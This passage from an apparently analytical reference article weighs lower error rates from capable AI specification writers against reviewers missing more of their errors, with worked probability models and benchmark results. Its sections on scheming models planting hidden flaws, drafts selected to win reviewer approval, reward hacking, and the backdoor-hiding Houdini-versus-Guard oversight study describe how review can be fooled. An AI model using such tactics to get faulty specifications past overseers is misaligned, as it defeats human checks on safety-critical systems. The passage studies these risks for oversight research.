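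Few people claim that today's models sabotage specifications, but some already take precautions. In the discussion under *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a blog post about AI-written proofs, one commenter describes writing the top-level statements with as little AI help as possible, so that they contain only the commenter's own "(hopefully random) mistakes" and no adversarial manipulation. This precaution makes sense even if the model would have made fewer mistakes, because random mistakes don't all favour the same party. But it gives up most of the benefit of having a capable model write the specification.

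Correctness training is not enough against this version, because a model with long-term aims could write faithful specifications throughout training and keep those aims afterwards. The remedy has to either make the outcome independent of the author's motives, as the commenter's does, or supply evidence about those motives. Carlsmith calls the second approach process-focused evaluation. A manager whose checks would catch accidental bugs but not deliberately hidden ones can still rely on those checks if there is good evidence that the employee isn't hiding any. For AI models, such evidence might come from studying their behaviour across many situations or from tools that examine their internal workings.

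Carlsmith also gives reasons to think the problem may not arise soon. In April 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. He also found it plausible that the first models able to do alignment research as well as the best humans would not scheme either, especially if developers built them in much the same way as current models. Such work might not require long-term goals or much awareness of the model's own situation. Writing a specification seems to require even less of both, since the model needs to know about things like patients and sensors, not about itself.

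He is more hopeful about getting safe work from models, even scheming ones, when people can test the results or check them formally. This is reassuring for proofs but less so for specifications, because no formal check can establish that a specification is faithful.

### Whether the author's ability also helps the reviewer

Writing persuasively and writing clearly may be largely the same skill. The explanation of the sensor-reading rule was explicit that the rule uses the reading and that the proof assumes nothing about physiology. A specialist who knows that sensors lag can see from this exactly where to object, and more quickly than from the formula. A worse writer might have expressed the same choice only in notation. Clear writing should therefore make it easier to reject a specification for something stated in it, but may make it harder to reject one for something omitted, because a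 clear and orderly explanation also seems complete.

Supporters of formal methods add that the reviewer has relatively little to read. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay published at Stanford, argues that a person only has to check that one formal statement matches the informal one, instead of following hundreds of pages of proof. It calls this "dramatically cheaper" but concedes that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that subtleties may get lost when AI translates between formal and ordinary language, but that "this seems like a manageable risk".

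This is more convincing for a mathematical theorem or a sorting program than for the pump. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* explains that a statement has to be much longer to cover more of the system around a program, and may then be as hard to review as the program was. The sensor-reading rule fits on one line, but a faithful rule needs a world model, which the reviewer also has to check.

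A capable author can also help find its own errors. The hospital could ask the model for a dose that the rule allows but a doctor would forbid. If the model describes the patient who ends up at 50, the hospital can confirm the problem with a subtraction, without trusting the model.

A commenter in *can we safely automate alignment research*, a discussion thread about Carlsmith's essay, points out that a person can usually verify a model's claim that something specific is missing from a piece of work, but nobody can verify that nothing is missing when the model answers "nope, looks good". Carlsmith replies that, as long as the model isn't scheming, getting good suggestions from it is much the same problem as in other fields, where developers have strong commercial reasons to solve it.

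Self-criticism can miss faults even when no model is scheming. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote specifications and code for verified checkers. Independent reviewers, working with concrete counterexamples, found defects that the agents' own tests had missed. An author that overlooked the sensor's lag when it wrote the rule may well overlook it again when it checks the rule.

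Training models for approval can make the problem worse by rewarding reassurance, and the commenter in the thread reports already seeing models leave out a key confusion to please. Rewarding a model for each real fault it finds would have the opposite effect. But a model whose goals were served by the gap would have no reason to point it out, so the hospital would have to ask someone else.

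## When a lower error rate outweighs weaker review

The favourable case is about the error rate and the counterargument is about the miss rate, so both can be true. Someone who relies on an approved specification cares how often a wrong one gets through, which is the error rate multiplied by the miss rate.

### Two measures

The following model is this reference's own, and the numbers in its examples are illustrative. Let e be the error rate, m the miss rate, and a the share of faithful specifications that the reviewer accepts. Of all the specifications the author model writes, the share that are both wrong and accepted is

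e·m

Of the specifications the reviewer accepts, the share that are wrong is

em / (em + (1 − e)a)

The denominator is everything the reviewer accepts, wrong and faithful together. With a at 90 per cent, three author models compare as follows:

| Author model | e | m | Wrong and accepted, out of all | Wrong, out of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 40% | 30% | 12% | 18.2% |
| Stronger, large gain | 10% | 60% | 6% | 6.9% |
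| Stronger, small gain | 20% | 70% | 14% | 16.3% |

With the large gain, the stronger model is better on both measures even though the reviewer misses twice the share of errors, as the critics predict. With the small gain, it is better on only one. Out of 100 specifications, the reviewer accepts 14 wrong ones instead of 12, but also 72 faithful ones instead of 54, so an accepted specification is slightly more likely to be faithful.

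### What happens after a rejection

If a rejection is final and the hospital keeps giving insulin by hand, e·m is the chance that a request ends with a wrong specification in use. Multiplying e·m by the number of drafts gives the number of accepted errors, which can grow even when each review improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while applications triple, so that harmful approvals rise by half.

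If the hospital instead asks for a fresh, independent draft after every rejection until the reviewer accepts one, the second measure applies. Let r be the share of drafts the reviewer rejects. The chance of ending with a wrong specification is em on the first draft, r·em on the second, and so on:

em + r·em + r²·em + … = em / (1 − r)

This is the second measure, since 1 − r is the share of drafts the reviewer accepts. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the equivalent formula for a language model that keeps answering a question until a checker accepts the answer.

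Most hospitals would presumably stop asking for new drafts at some point. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a formula for the chance of ending with a correct answer within N attempts. The matching formula for a wrong answer is em(1 − rᴺ)/(1 − r), which equals e·m for one draft and approaches the second measure as N grows. The reviewer rejects 34 per cent of the weaker model's drafts and 14 per cent of the drafts from the stronger model with the small gain. Allowing one replacement is enough to reverse the models' order, since the chance of ending with a wrong specification is then 16.1 per cent with the weaker model and 16.0 per cent with the stronger.

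These formulas treat every request as equally hard, which is unrealistic. Iyengar reports that a small Llama model solved problems from a mathematics benchmark 27 per cent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96 per cent of them. The measured solve rates give only 61 per cent, because the model almost never solves about a third of the problems.

Suppose the weaker author model has an error rate of 5 per cent on half of the hospital's requests and 75 per cent on the other half. The average is still 40 per cent, and e·m is still 12 per cent. But with redrawing, about 2 per cent of the easy requests and 50 per cent of the hard ones end with a wrong specification, which is 26 per cent overall instead of 18.2. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports this effect in AI-written programs.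 The accepted program was wrong more often as the number of allowed attempts grew, because the easy tasks were finished early and the later attempts went to the hard ones.

A reviewer may also send a draft back for repair instead of asking for a new one. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) models one round of checking in which some errors lie in a blind spot. The checker flags each error outside the blind spot with probability δ, and a flag leads to a repair with probability ρ. If the checker flags none of the errors in the blind spot, and b is their share of all errors, the effective miss rate is 1 − (1 − b)δρ. This rate can't fall below b, even if the checker flags every error outside the blind spot and every flag leads to a repair.

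### How far the miss rate can rise

The second measure is easier to work with as odds. The odds that an accepted specification is wrong are

[e/(1 − e)] · [m/a]

The first factor is the odds that a draft is wrong, and the second is how much more or less readily the reviewer accepts wrong drafts than faithful ones. If e′, m′ and a′ are the stronger model's values, the two models break even when

[e′/(1 − e′)] · [m′/a′] = [e/(1 − e)] · [m/a]

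and the stronger model is better when the left side is smaller. On the first measure, it is better when e′m′ is smaller than em.

If the error rate halves from 40 to 20 per cent, the miss rate can therefore double from 30 to 60 per cent before e·m gets worse. The odds that a draft is wrong fall by more than half, from 2/3 to 1/4, so the miss rate can reach 80 per cent before the second measure gets worse. At miss rates between 60 and 80 per cent, e·m is worse than before but the second measure is better.

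The miss rate can't exceed 100 per cent, which limits how much persuasive writing can weaken review. If the stronger model's error rate is below 12 per cent, even a reviewer who accepts everything will let through fewer wrong specifications than with the weaker model. The stronger model is then the better choice on this measure, though it may still make too many errors for an insulin pump.

A higher miss rate also does less harm if the reviewer accepts more faithful specifications too, because the odds depend only on the ratio m/a. Iyengar compared wrong answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model, using 19 reward models (AI models that score answers) as checkers. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar set the mark separately for each Llama model so that 90 per cent of its correct answers passed, only 9 did. The larger model's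 answers had scored higher whether they were correct or wrong, and a stricter mark removed the effect. A pass/fail test has no mark to adjust, and it is unclear whether a human reviewer could make the same correction.

Data on AI-written programs show both effects. Stroebl and colleagues reviewed the programs with a short set of tests and used a much more thorough set to establish which were correct. Iyengar analysed their data and found that the short tests passed 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs from a weak model, Vicuna-7B, and 31 per cent of those from GPT-4o. Yet Stroebl and colleagues found that, among the programs that passed the short tests, those from stronger models were wrong less often.

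In mathematics, weaker review can cancel most of the gain from a lower error rate. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had language models check each other's solutions. One checker missed 32 per cent of the wrong solutions by a weaker model and 83 per cent of those by a stronger one. *Hard2Verify* (2025) also found that AI checkers spot a weaker model's errors more easily. In one of the comparisons by Zhou and colleagues, on fairly easy problems, the larger of two models led in accuracy by 10.3 percentage points before checking and by 2.5 among the solutions the checker accepted. These tasks have definite answers and automatic checkers, so neither result gives values of e or m for specifications that people review.

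### Choosing the draft that reviewers like best

A capable author model can write many drafts with little effort and submit the one reviewers are likely to prefer. This can raise the miss rate even if the individual drafts stay the same.

Suppose that 80 per cent of drafts are faithful, 18 per cent are plainly wrong, and 2 per cent are wrong but unusually tidy. Reviewers like the tidy ones best and the plainly wrong ones least. They accept 90 per cent of the tidy wrong drafts they see and 20 per cent of the plainly wrong ones. The author model submits only the best-liked draft:

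| Drafts written | Submitted draft is wrong (e) | Miss rate (m) | Wrong and accepted (e·m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 27% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 7.2% | 59% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 84% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 90% | 16.5% |

Writing a second draft lowers the error rate, because a plainly wrong draft is then submitted only if both are plainly wrong. Further drafts mainly give the author model more chances to produce a wrong draft that looks right. With ten drafts, the error rate is almost back to its one-draft level, but the reviewer now misses nearly all the errors.

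Dorner and colleagues prove that picking the highest-scoring of N answers can become less accurate as N grows only if, somewhere on the checker's scale, a higher score is weaker evidence that the answer is correct. In the example, this happens at the top of the scale, where every draft is wrong. They also prove that accuracy with few drafts doesn't predict accuracy with many. A hospital that tried one draft and then two would have concluded that selection was safe.

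*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the "hacking threshold". An imperfect score doesn't always have one. For example, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a score that is too high by the same amount for every output, so it still ranks them all correctly. The damage comes from rewarding a feature that is more common in wrong specifications than in faithful ones, such as a proof that needs no assumptions about the patient.

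### A reviewer who checks less, and errors that cost more

The miss rate can also depend directly on the error rate, because *Flow-by-Flow* notes that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A reviewer may also decide that checking isn't worth the time.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI model that reviewed financial statements drafted by AI. Its instructions put the time for a full check at 27 minutes and the time lost to a missed error at ten hours. Checking every line therefore saved time on average only if more than 4.5 per cent (27/600) of the drafts contained an error. The reviewer checked more when told that the error rate was higher. It corrected the wrong figure all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed one, so the errors it missed were ones where it hadn't looked up the relevant lines.

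A reviewer who checks less as the author model improves can let more errors through than before. Say the error rate is 5 per cent and a full check misses a tenth of the errors, so 0.5 per cent of drafts are wrong and accepted. If the error rate drops to 4 per cent and the reviewer stops checking, all 4 per cent get through. Stopping is sensible if a missed error wastes ten hours, as an accounting error might, but an error in a pump's specification could kill someone.

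The comparison must therefore also include the average loss L from each accepted error, which makes the expected loss per draft e·m·L. The stronger model with the large gain halved e·m from 12 to 6 per cent, so doubling L would cancel its advantage. With redrawing, L would have to grow by a factor of about 2.6 to cancel it. L might grow because people trust capable models with more dangerous systems, or because the remaining errors are more serious, but this calculation can't show whether it does.

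Stroebl and colleagues show how much the best limit on redrawing depends on the penalty for accepting a wrong program. They gave each correct program a benefit of 1 and each accepted wrong one a penalty. When the penalty was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computation was free. At a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

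### An author that is always trying to get past the reviewer

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model a related problem with different assumptions. A "Houdini" tries to get something past a "Guard", and each has an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. If the ratings are E_H and E_G, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Each rating is flat while the AI is too weak to play, rises linearly with its general capability, and flattens again once more capability no longer helps. Nothing in the model corresponds to e, because the Houdini is always an adversary. The model describes the miss rate when the author has aims of its own, and it omits the main benefit of capability in the favourable case. But it allows the reviewer to improve too, whereas the three worked cases change only the author.

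Treating a Guard's defeat as a missed error combines the two models. If the miss rate is 30 per cent and the author gains 200 points on the reviewer, the miss rate rises to about 57 per cent. An error rate of 40 per cent would then have to fall to about 21 per cent or lower to keep e·m from rising. If the reviewer also gains 200 points, the miss rate doesn't change, so any fall in the error rate lowers e·m.

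Engels and colleagues measured ratings in four games between language models, and the results differed widely. In debates, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters did not. In another game, one model, the Houdini, hides a backdoor in a program, and another, the Guard, tries to detect it. Capability helped the Houdini more than the Guard because stronger Houdinis more often produced a backdoor that worked. The Guard was no more likely to miss a working backdoor if a stronger model had written it.

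That result is only weak evidence against a simple link between capability and deceptive skill, because Engels and colleagues prompted the models to deceive and say that the backdoors were often obvious to humans. They also estimated how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini 400 points more capable in general, if intermediate models could oversee one another in steps. They put the success rate at 10.0 per cent for backdoors and 51.7 per cent for debate, where a judge who guesses is right half the time.

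## Whether stronger models' specifications are measurably more faithful

A stronger author model makes up for weaker review only if its error rate falls far enough. To measure that rate, someone has to judge which specifications are faithful without relying on the model that wrote them. In the insulin pump example, only the hospital could do that. Researchers have therefore mostly used small programming problems, where they can check a specification against inputs with known right and wrong outputs instead of asking the requester.

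In a 2024 study using this approach, Madeline Endres and colleagues had language models turn plain-language descriptions into postconditions, then checked whether the postconditions rejected programs with deliberate bugs. The models of that period, including the three that Lahiri compares, are now far behind the best current models. Four studies from 2026 use newer models and mostly stricter tests.

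### What counts as a pass

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) tested six models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. Each model received the description of an exercise and a working program, and wrote a specification in Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs. One exercise is to sort only the items at every third position in a list. To test a specification of this, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview an input list and the correct output, and asked it to prove that the specification allows the pair. A specification passed if Gemini found a proof for every correct pair (about 756 per exercise on average) and for none of ten incorrect pairs.

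Rocq checks every proof, so a successful one is conclusive, but a failed attempt may mean only that the prover was too weak to handle a correct specification. To see how often this happens, Yang and colleagues ran the same test on specifications that people with years of experience in theorem proving had written and reviewed. Gemini proved all the correct pairs for only 50 of the 164, or 30.49 per cent. Most of those failures probably come from the prover, since the experts are unlikely to have got more than two thirds of these simple exercises wrong. The models' pass rates are therefore better read as lower limits on the share of their specifications that handle the correct pairs properly.

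Agarwal and colleagues reduced this problem by making specifications executable. If the Verus verifier can't determine whether a specification allows a pair, their software compiles the specification into an ordinary program and runs it on that pair. Their 581 problems come from Codeforces, a programming competition site, as do many of the test cases. After a competitor's program passes the official tests, other competitors can try to break it with an input known as a hack. A successful hack supplies a wrong output that a real program produced, and an invalid hack supplies an input that the precondition should exclude. Each problem has an average of 55 wrong outputs and 21 invalid inputs, besides many valid ones, and a specification passes only if it classifies all of them correctly.

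This standard is demanding, but it covers only a sample of behaviours, so a specification that passes may still be unfaithful in a case that no competitor thought of.

### How much of the gain is syntax

In the Rocq study, GPT-4o passed on 4.27 per cent of the exercises and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 28.05 per cent. Much of this gap disappears when specifications that don't compile are left out, so the pass rates overstate the gain in faithfulness. The last column below is calculated from the study's counts.

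| Author model | Compiled, out of 164 | Passed | Passed, out of those that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 | 3 | 9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 | 24 | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 110 | 25 | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 128 | 46 | 36% |

If Gemini's 128 compiled specifications had passed at the same rate as GPT-4o's compiled specifications, about 37 would have passed instead of 46. So roughly three quarters of Gemini's extra passes over GPT-4o, 30 of 39, come from writing valid Rocq more often. Among specifications that compiled, those from GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus passed slightly less often than GPT-4o's.

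The newer models may still understand requests better, because GPT-4o's 24 compiled specifications probably belong to easier exercises. Of the 11 exercises that at least one of the three weaker models passed, 6 involved only single numbers, although such exercises make up about a quarter of the set. Of the 49 exercises about text strings, the weaker models passed 2 between them, and the stronger ones passed another 20. A fair comparison would use only exercises on which both models' specifications compiled. GPT-4o's rate is also based on only 24 specifications, so a single extra pass would raise it by about four percentage points.

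The compilation errors matter little for safety, because the compiler rejects every specification that contains one, so no reviewer could accept it by mistake. Yang and colleagues classified all 156 compilation errors from the three strongest models. In 45 per cent, the model had mixed up types, for instance by treating two kinds of integer that Rocq keeps apart as the same. Another 22 per cent were missing library imports. The error rate that matters to the hospital is the one among specifications that pass the automatic checks.

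The Rocq study provides little evidence on whether stronger models' specifications are more faithful. Every specification that passed on all the correct pairs also passed on the incorrect ones, and Yang and colleagues infer that such specifications are usually precise enough. But the test for incorrect pairs was lenient. Gemini first assessed whether the specification allowed the pair, and attempted a proof only if its answer was yes. A specification that was too weak would therefore have passed if Gemini missed the weakness.

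The ranking of the models is also less reliable because they ran under different conditions. Gemini and GPT-5, the two that passed most often, ran with reasoning switched on, so they could work through a problem before answering. The two Claude models and DeepSeek ran without it. Gemini also had the advantage of proving its own specifications. The researchers found little sign of bias, since the other models did no better over the full set of tests when they proved their own specifications. On the first test case, though, Claude 4.5 Opus proved 83 of its own specifications and Gemini proved only 74 of them, even though Gemini was slightly better at proving the human-written ones. Models may find specifications in their own style easier to prove.

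"Capability" may also be too broad a term. DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as GPT-5 on a benchmark of repairs to real software (66 per cent compared with 65), but it passed 1.22 per cent of the specification exercises, compared with 15.24 per cent for GPT-5. The two models with the best scores in competition mathematics also wrote the most specifications that passed. Six models with different reasoning settings are not enough to establish which skill matters, but general progress in coding evidently doesn't guarantee progress in writing specifications.

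### Specifications that allow too much

The Codeforces tests are better at finding specifications that are too weak. In the table below, the first column of figures gives the share of all problems on which a model's specification allowed everything it should. The second gives the share on which it also rejected everything it should. The third, calculated from the other two, gives the share of specifications that were too weak among those that allowed everything they should.

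| Author model | Allows all correct cases | Passes all tests | Too weak, out of the first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% | 6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% | 12% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% | 13% |

The last three are open-weight models, and each passed on about a quarter of the problems or fewer, while the first three each passed on at least half. Syntax again explains some of this gap, because compilation errors dominate the open-weight models' failures on several kinds of test. The limits of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem may also contribute, because they gave slow or expensive models fewer chances to revise.

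The last column is closer to what a reviewer faces. If a reviewer tested specifications only on examples of correct behaviour and accepted any that allowed every example, a quarter of those accepted from GPT-5.3-Codex would be wrong. The share is about the same for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which passed less than half as often. The reviewer would wrongly accept 18.8 per cent of all the specifications GPT-5.3-Codex wrote but only 3.3 per cent of GLM-5.1's, because most of the weaker model's failures are too obvious to pass this check. The critics predict this rise in the miss rate, but the reviewer would wrongly accept only 4.6 per cent from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model overall, so the effect doesn't simply grow with capability.

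The tests caught specifications that allow wrong answers. In one problem, the task is to sort numbers into pairs so that the two numbers in each pair share no divisor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that only forbids pairs in which both numbers are even, so it allows 3 and 6, which are both divisible by 3. In another, the task is to choose four sticks from a given collection that form a rectangle with the smallest possible value of perimeter squared divided by area. Kimi K2.6's specification requires only that the four sticks form two pairs of equal length, so it allows sticks that aren't in the collection. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification requires a rectangle that the available sticks can form, but doesn't require that value to be as small as possible.

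Hillel Wayne, who writes about and teaches TLA+, has observed that models write the obvious properties and miss the subtle ones. The stick problem fits his description, and it also shows that what counts as obvious can depend on the model. A reviewer would probably notice that Kimi's specification doesn't use the collection before noticing that GPT-5.3-Codex's doesn't require the minimum, but one problem isn't enough to show that this is typical.

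A cleverer approach can also make a specification too strong. On a problem about points inside circles, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the right answer using a complicated union of intervals, and its specification rejected correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6's simpler, column-by-column specification passed.

All the models fail more often on harder problems. Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got the specification wrong on 10 per cent of the easiest problems and 50 per cent of the hardest, though the hardest group is small.

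### Knowing the answer and writing the specification

The favourable case assumes that a model which understands a request better will write a better specification. Agarwal and colleagues tested understanding separately by having GPT-5.3-Codex solve, in Python, 187 problems that it had specified wrongly and for which tests could fairly judge an ordinary program. It solved 153, or 82 per cent, so it had apparently understood most of the problems that it specified wrongly.

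The comparison is a little unfair to the specifications, because a program never has to recognise an invalid input. For example, the description of one problem about rectangles guarantees that all but at most one of them share a common point. A program can rely on this guarantee without stating it, but a faithful specification has to include it, and both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex left it out of the precondition. The pump has many such conditions, including its sensor's maximum lag.

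The model was also inconsistent. Agarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.3-Codex three times on the whole set, and its score hardly moved (57.8, 55.9 and 56.6 per cent), but it passed on different problems each time. It passed at least once on 439 of the 581 problems and all three times on only 202. On the other 237 of those 439, it could write a specification that passed but didn't do so every time. A way to tell good drafts from bad ones would help with these problems, but it isn't clear that more understanding would.

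Having the same model review its specifications helps somewhat. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged 527 of its own specifications that compiled, it accepted 49 (26 per cent) of the 191 that failed the tests and rejected 26 of the 336 that passed. Keeping only the accepted specifications would reduce the share that fail the tests from 36 per cent to 14 per cent.

### When the author model sees a faulty program

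In practice, a model writing a specification often receives a program as well as a request, and the program may contain the mistake the specification is supposed to catch. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* tests this situation with 903 faulty C programs written by human competitors. Three models received the problem description and the program, with no warning that the program was wrong, and wrote specifications in ACSL, a notation for C programs. All three ran without reasoning.

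A faithful specification should make verification fail here, but a nonsensical one will too, so the researchers also ran each specification on up to 40 test cases. They counted it as correct if verification failed and the specification accepted fewer than 60 per cent of the program's wrong results. That threshold is generous, though moving it changed only about 2 per cent of the labels.

Capability made little difference to how often the models wrote a correct specification. GPT-5.5 did so for 26.02 per cent of the programs and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini for 24.58 per cent, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro just behind. But GPT-5.5 wrote valid ACSL for far more programs than GPT-5.4-mini, 727 compared with 490.

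The automatic check is unreliable for GPT-5.5's specifications. It couldn't classify 303 of them, against 82 from GPT-5.4-mini, largely because GPT-5.5 defines more auxiliary concepts that the testing tool can't run. The rates above hold if none of the unclassified specifications are correct. If all of them are, GPT-5.5's rate rises to 60 per cent and GPT-5.4-mini's to 34 per cent. People who examined 50 specifications from each model found 15 correct ones from GPT-5.5, where the check had found 7, and 14 from GPT-5.4-mini, where it had found 12. The sample wasn't representative enough to correct the totals, but it suggests that the check misses more correct specifications from the stronger model.

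Another comparison avoids the unclassified cases. The researchers also gave the models 500 correct programs with their descriptions. A useful specification should let correct programs through verification and stop faulty ones, so the gap between the two rates says something about faithfulness:

| Author model | Valid specifications that verified a correct program | Valid specifications that verified a faulty program |
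|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 of 269 (27%) | 83 of 490 (17%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78 of 253 (31%) | 69 of 513 (13%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 126 of 384 (33%) | 33 of 727 (5%) |

Correct programs passed verification against GPT-5.4-mini's specifications about 1.6 times as often as faulty ones did. With GPT-5.5's specifications, they passed about 7 times as often. Correct programs also passed most often with GPT-5.5's specifications, so the low pass rate for faulty programs can't just be due to specifications that are too complicated for any proof to succeed. This is perhaps the clearest sign in the four studies that a stronger model's specifications are more faithful and not merely better formed.

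GPT-5.5 also copied a faulty program's mistake into its specification 27 times, compared with 48 for GPT-5.4-mini. The number of specifications that were too weak fell much further, from 35 to 6, so copying accounts for a larger share of the faulty programs that GPT-5.5's specifications let through.

Counting only successful proofs would have been misleading. When GPT-5.5 was given only a correct program, 183 of its 500 specifications led to a successful proof, but when it was also given the description, only 126 did. One problem describes a diamond of squares that grows by adding a border at each step. Given the description, GPT-5.5 defined the number of squares in the same step-by-step way, and the prover couldn't show that this matches the program's formula, 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the program, GPT-5.5 copied the formula, and the proof succeeded immediately. The first specification is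 closer to the request, but a reward for successful proofs would favour the second, just as it would favour the pump's sensor-reading rule.

### Feedback and general capability

Wang and colleagues tested the most recent models in the four studies. They trained models to write Lean specifications by running the specifications on test cases. Their own benchmark has 300 programming problems, which one researcher reviewed by hand. They also used Verina, an existing set of 189 problems with reference specifications, with and without test cases in the prompt. The table gives the share of specifications that passed on a single attempt.

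| Author model | Own benchmark | Verina, no test cases shown | Verina, test cases shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.7% | 77.8% | 86.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 43.8% | 69.2% | 77.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 51.9% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.8% | 42.1% | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.2% | 44.7% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.8% | 57.8% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.5% | 50.8% | 67.3% |
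| Qwen3.8-27B before training | 4.5% | 7.2% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 65.7% | 84.5% | 91.9% |

Claude Opus 5 scores higher than Claude Sonnet 5 throughout, as one would expect if general capability helps. GPT-5.6 Sol is well ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna on the new benchmark, but behind it on Verina unless both models see test cases. The test cases double Sol's score, but it is unclear from the scores whether they clarified the problem or only the form the evaluator expected. Differences between companies are even harder to interpret, because the DeepSeek models could write answers up to four times as long as the Claude and GPT models.

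Training made a larger difference than any of this. After training, Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model that had started near the bottom, overtook every frontier model on the new benchmark. A 9-billion-parameter model rose from 0.2 to 58.6 per cent, just above Claude Opus 5. Neither became more capable in general. The 27B model's score fell from 84.1 to 69.3 per cent on competition mathematics problems and from 84.5 to 74.2 per cent on graduate-level science questions.

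Part of the gain surely comes from familiarity with the format. The benchmark asks for Lean files with specific parts and layout, and the untrained models had rarely seen anything like them. In the first stage of training, the models imitated examples of good files, and the larger one reached 18.7 per cent. In the second, it received rewards from executed tests and a model judge, and reached 65.7 per cent. Imitation should have taught most of the format, so the second stage probably taught something more. The improvement on Verina also suggests this, because Verina scores specifications against reference specifications instead of using the judge from training.

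The second stage seems to have mostly made the model more reliable. Wang and colleagues let the larger model write 256 specifications per problem after the imitation stage, and at least one passed on 85.7 per cent of the problems. After the second stage, the model reached 88.2 per cent with only 8 attempts. The fully trained model also solved 33 problems within 256 attempts that the earlier model did not, so it could solve some new problems, but for most problems the earlier model could already write a passing specification and rarely did. GPT-5.3-Codex showed a milder form of this inconsistency, passing on different problems in each run.

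Feedback mainly strengthened the favourable case's premise about disposition, in that the model more often wrote the specification it was able to write. General capability may still limit what feedback can bring out. But for lowering the error rate on problems of this kind, training on about 12,600 problems with trustworthy answers, as here, seems to help more than using a more capable general model.

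Feedback during drafting also helps if it addresses meaning. On 75 harder competition problems, the trained model passed on 61.3 per cent when it had sixteen independent attempts, and on 82.7 per cent when it wrote one draft and revised it up to fifteen times using comments from the compiler and from model judges. With comments from the compiler alone, it passed on only 44.0 per cent, because it stopped as soon as a draft compiled. The judges that commented also helped decide whether the final draft passed, so some of the gain may come from satisfying those judges rather than from greater faithfulness.

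The ACSL experiments give a more mixed result. Each model first worked out what the program should do from the description alone, then revised its specification using comments from the verifier and a judge. On faulty programs, the smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, improved from 24.6 to 32.2 per cent, while GPT-5.5 improved only from 26.0 to 27.8. GPT-5.5's share of correct specifications peaked after the first revision and then fell. The automatic check probably undercounts GPT-5.5's correct specifications here too, but the decline is plausible because the verifier reports how the specification differs from the program. If the program is wrong, a model that removes the difference makes its specification worse. In Lean, the tests came from reference solutions, so following them brought the specification closer to the request.

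### Errors left after tests and judges have passed

All these scores depend on tests and judges that can be wrong. Wang and colleagues provide the best measure of how many errors these checks miss, because they also reviewed specifications by hand.

To build the collection, Kimi K3 wrote specifications and programs for 3,109 problems and repaired them for up to 18 rounds, until they passed every automatic test and judge. Only 34.8 per cent of the problems passed all stages at the first attempt, but 97.7 per cent did after repairs.

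The researchers then tried to prove, for each problem, that the two forms of its postcondition agree. This exposed mistakes in 31 problems, or 1 per cent. Most were in the form that states which outputs are right, which the tests never run. One of the researchers reviewed 300 problems against their descriptions and found errors in 21, and a further proof attempt revealed one more. In total, 22 of the 300 problems, or 7.3 per cent, contained errors despite having passed every other check.

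In nine of the problems, both forms of the postcondition contained the same misunderstanding. A proof that the two forms agree can't reveal an error they share. A person found these errors by comparing both forms with the problem description, which is unusually complete for contest problems.

The trained models' own specifications fared similarly, with reviewers finding 10 of the 100 accepted ones they checked to be wrong. If that rate holds for all the larger model's accepted specifications, about 59 per cent of its first attempts are faithful, not 65.7 per cent. The reviewers were members of the team and may have missed some errors, so the true figure may be lower.

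An error rate of 7 to 10 per cent after every automatic check would be far too high for an insulin pump. This rate also matters most for comparing the models that write specifications, because a reviewer sees only the specifications that pass the checks. Wang and colleagues report such a review for their own models but give no corresponding figure for Claude Opus 5 or the other frontier models they tested. If 5 per cent of the passing specifications from one of those models were wrong, and 15 per cent of those from another, their scores would not show the difference.

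## How well people catch a wrong specification

Wang and colleagues read by hand specifications that had passed every automatic check, and found errors in 7 to 10 per cent of them. To catch such an error in the insulin pump's specification, the reviewer has to work out what the formula allows and notice that it allows something the hospital doesn't want. The main studies of people reading formal specifications predate capable AI authors, so they show how readers handle formulas that weren't written to win their approval.

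### Reading temporal logic

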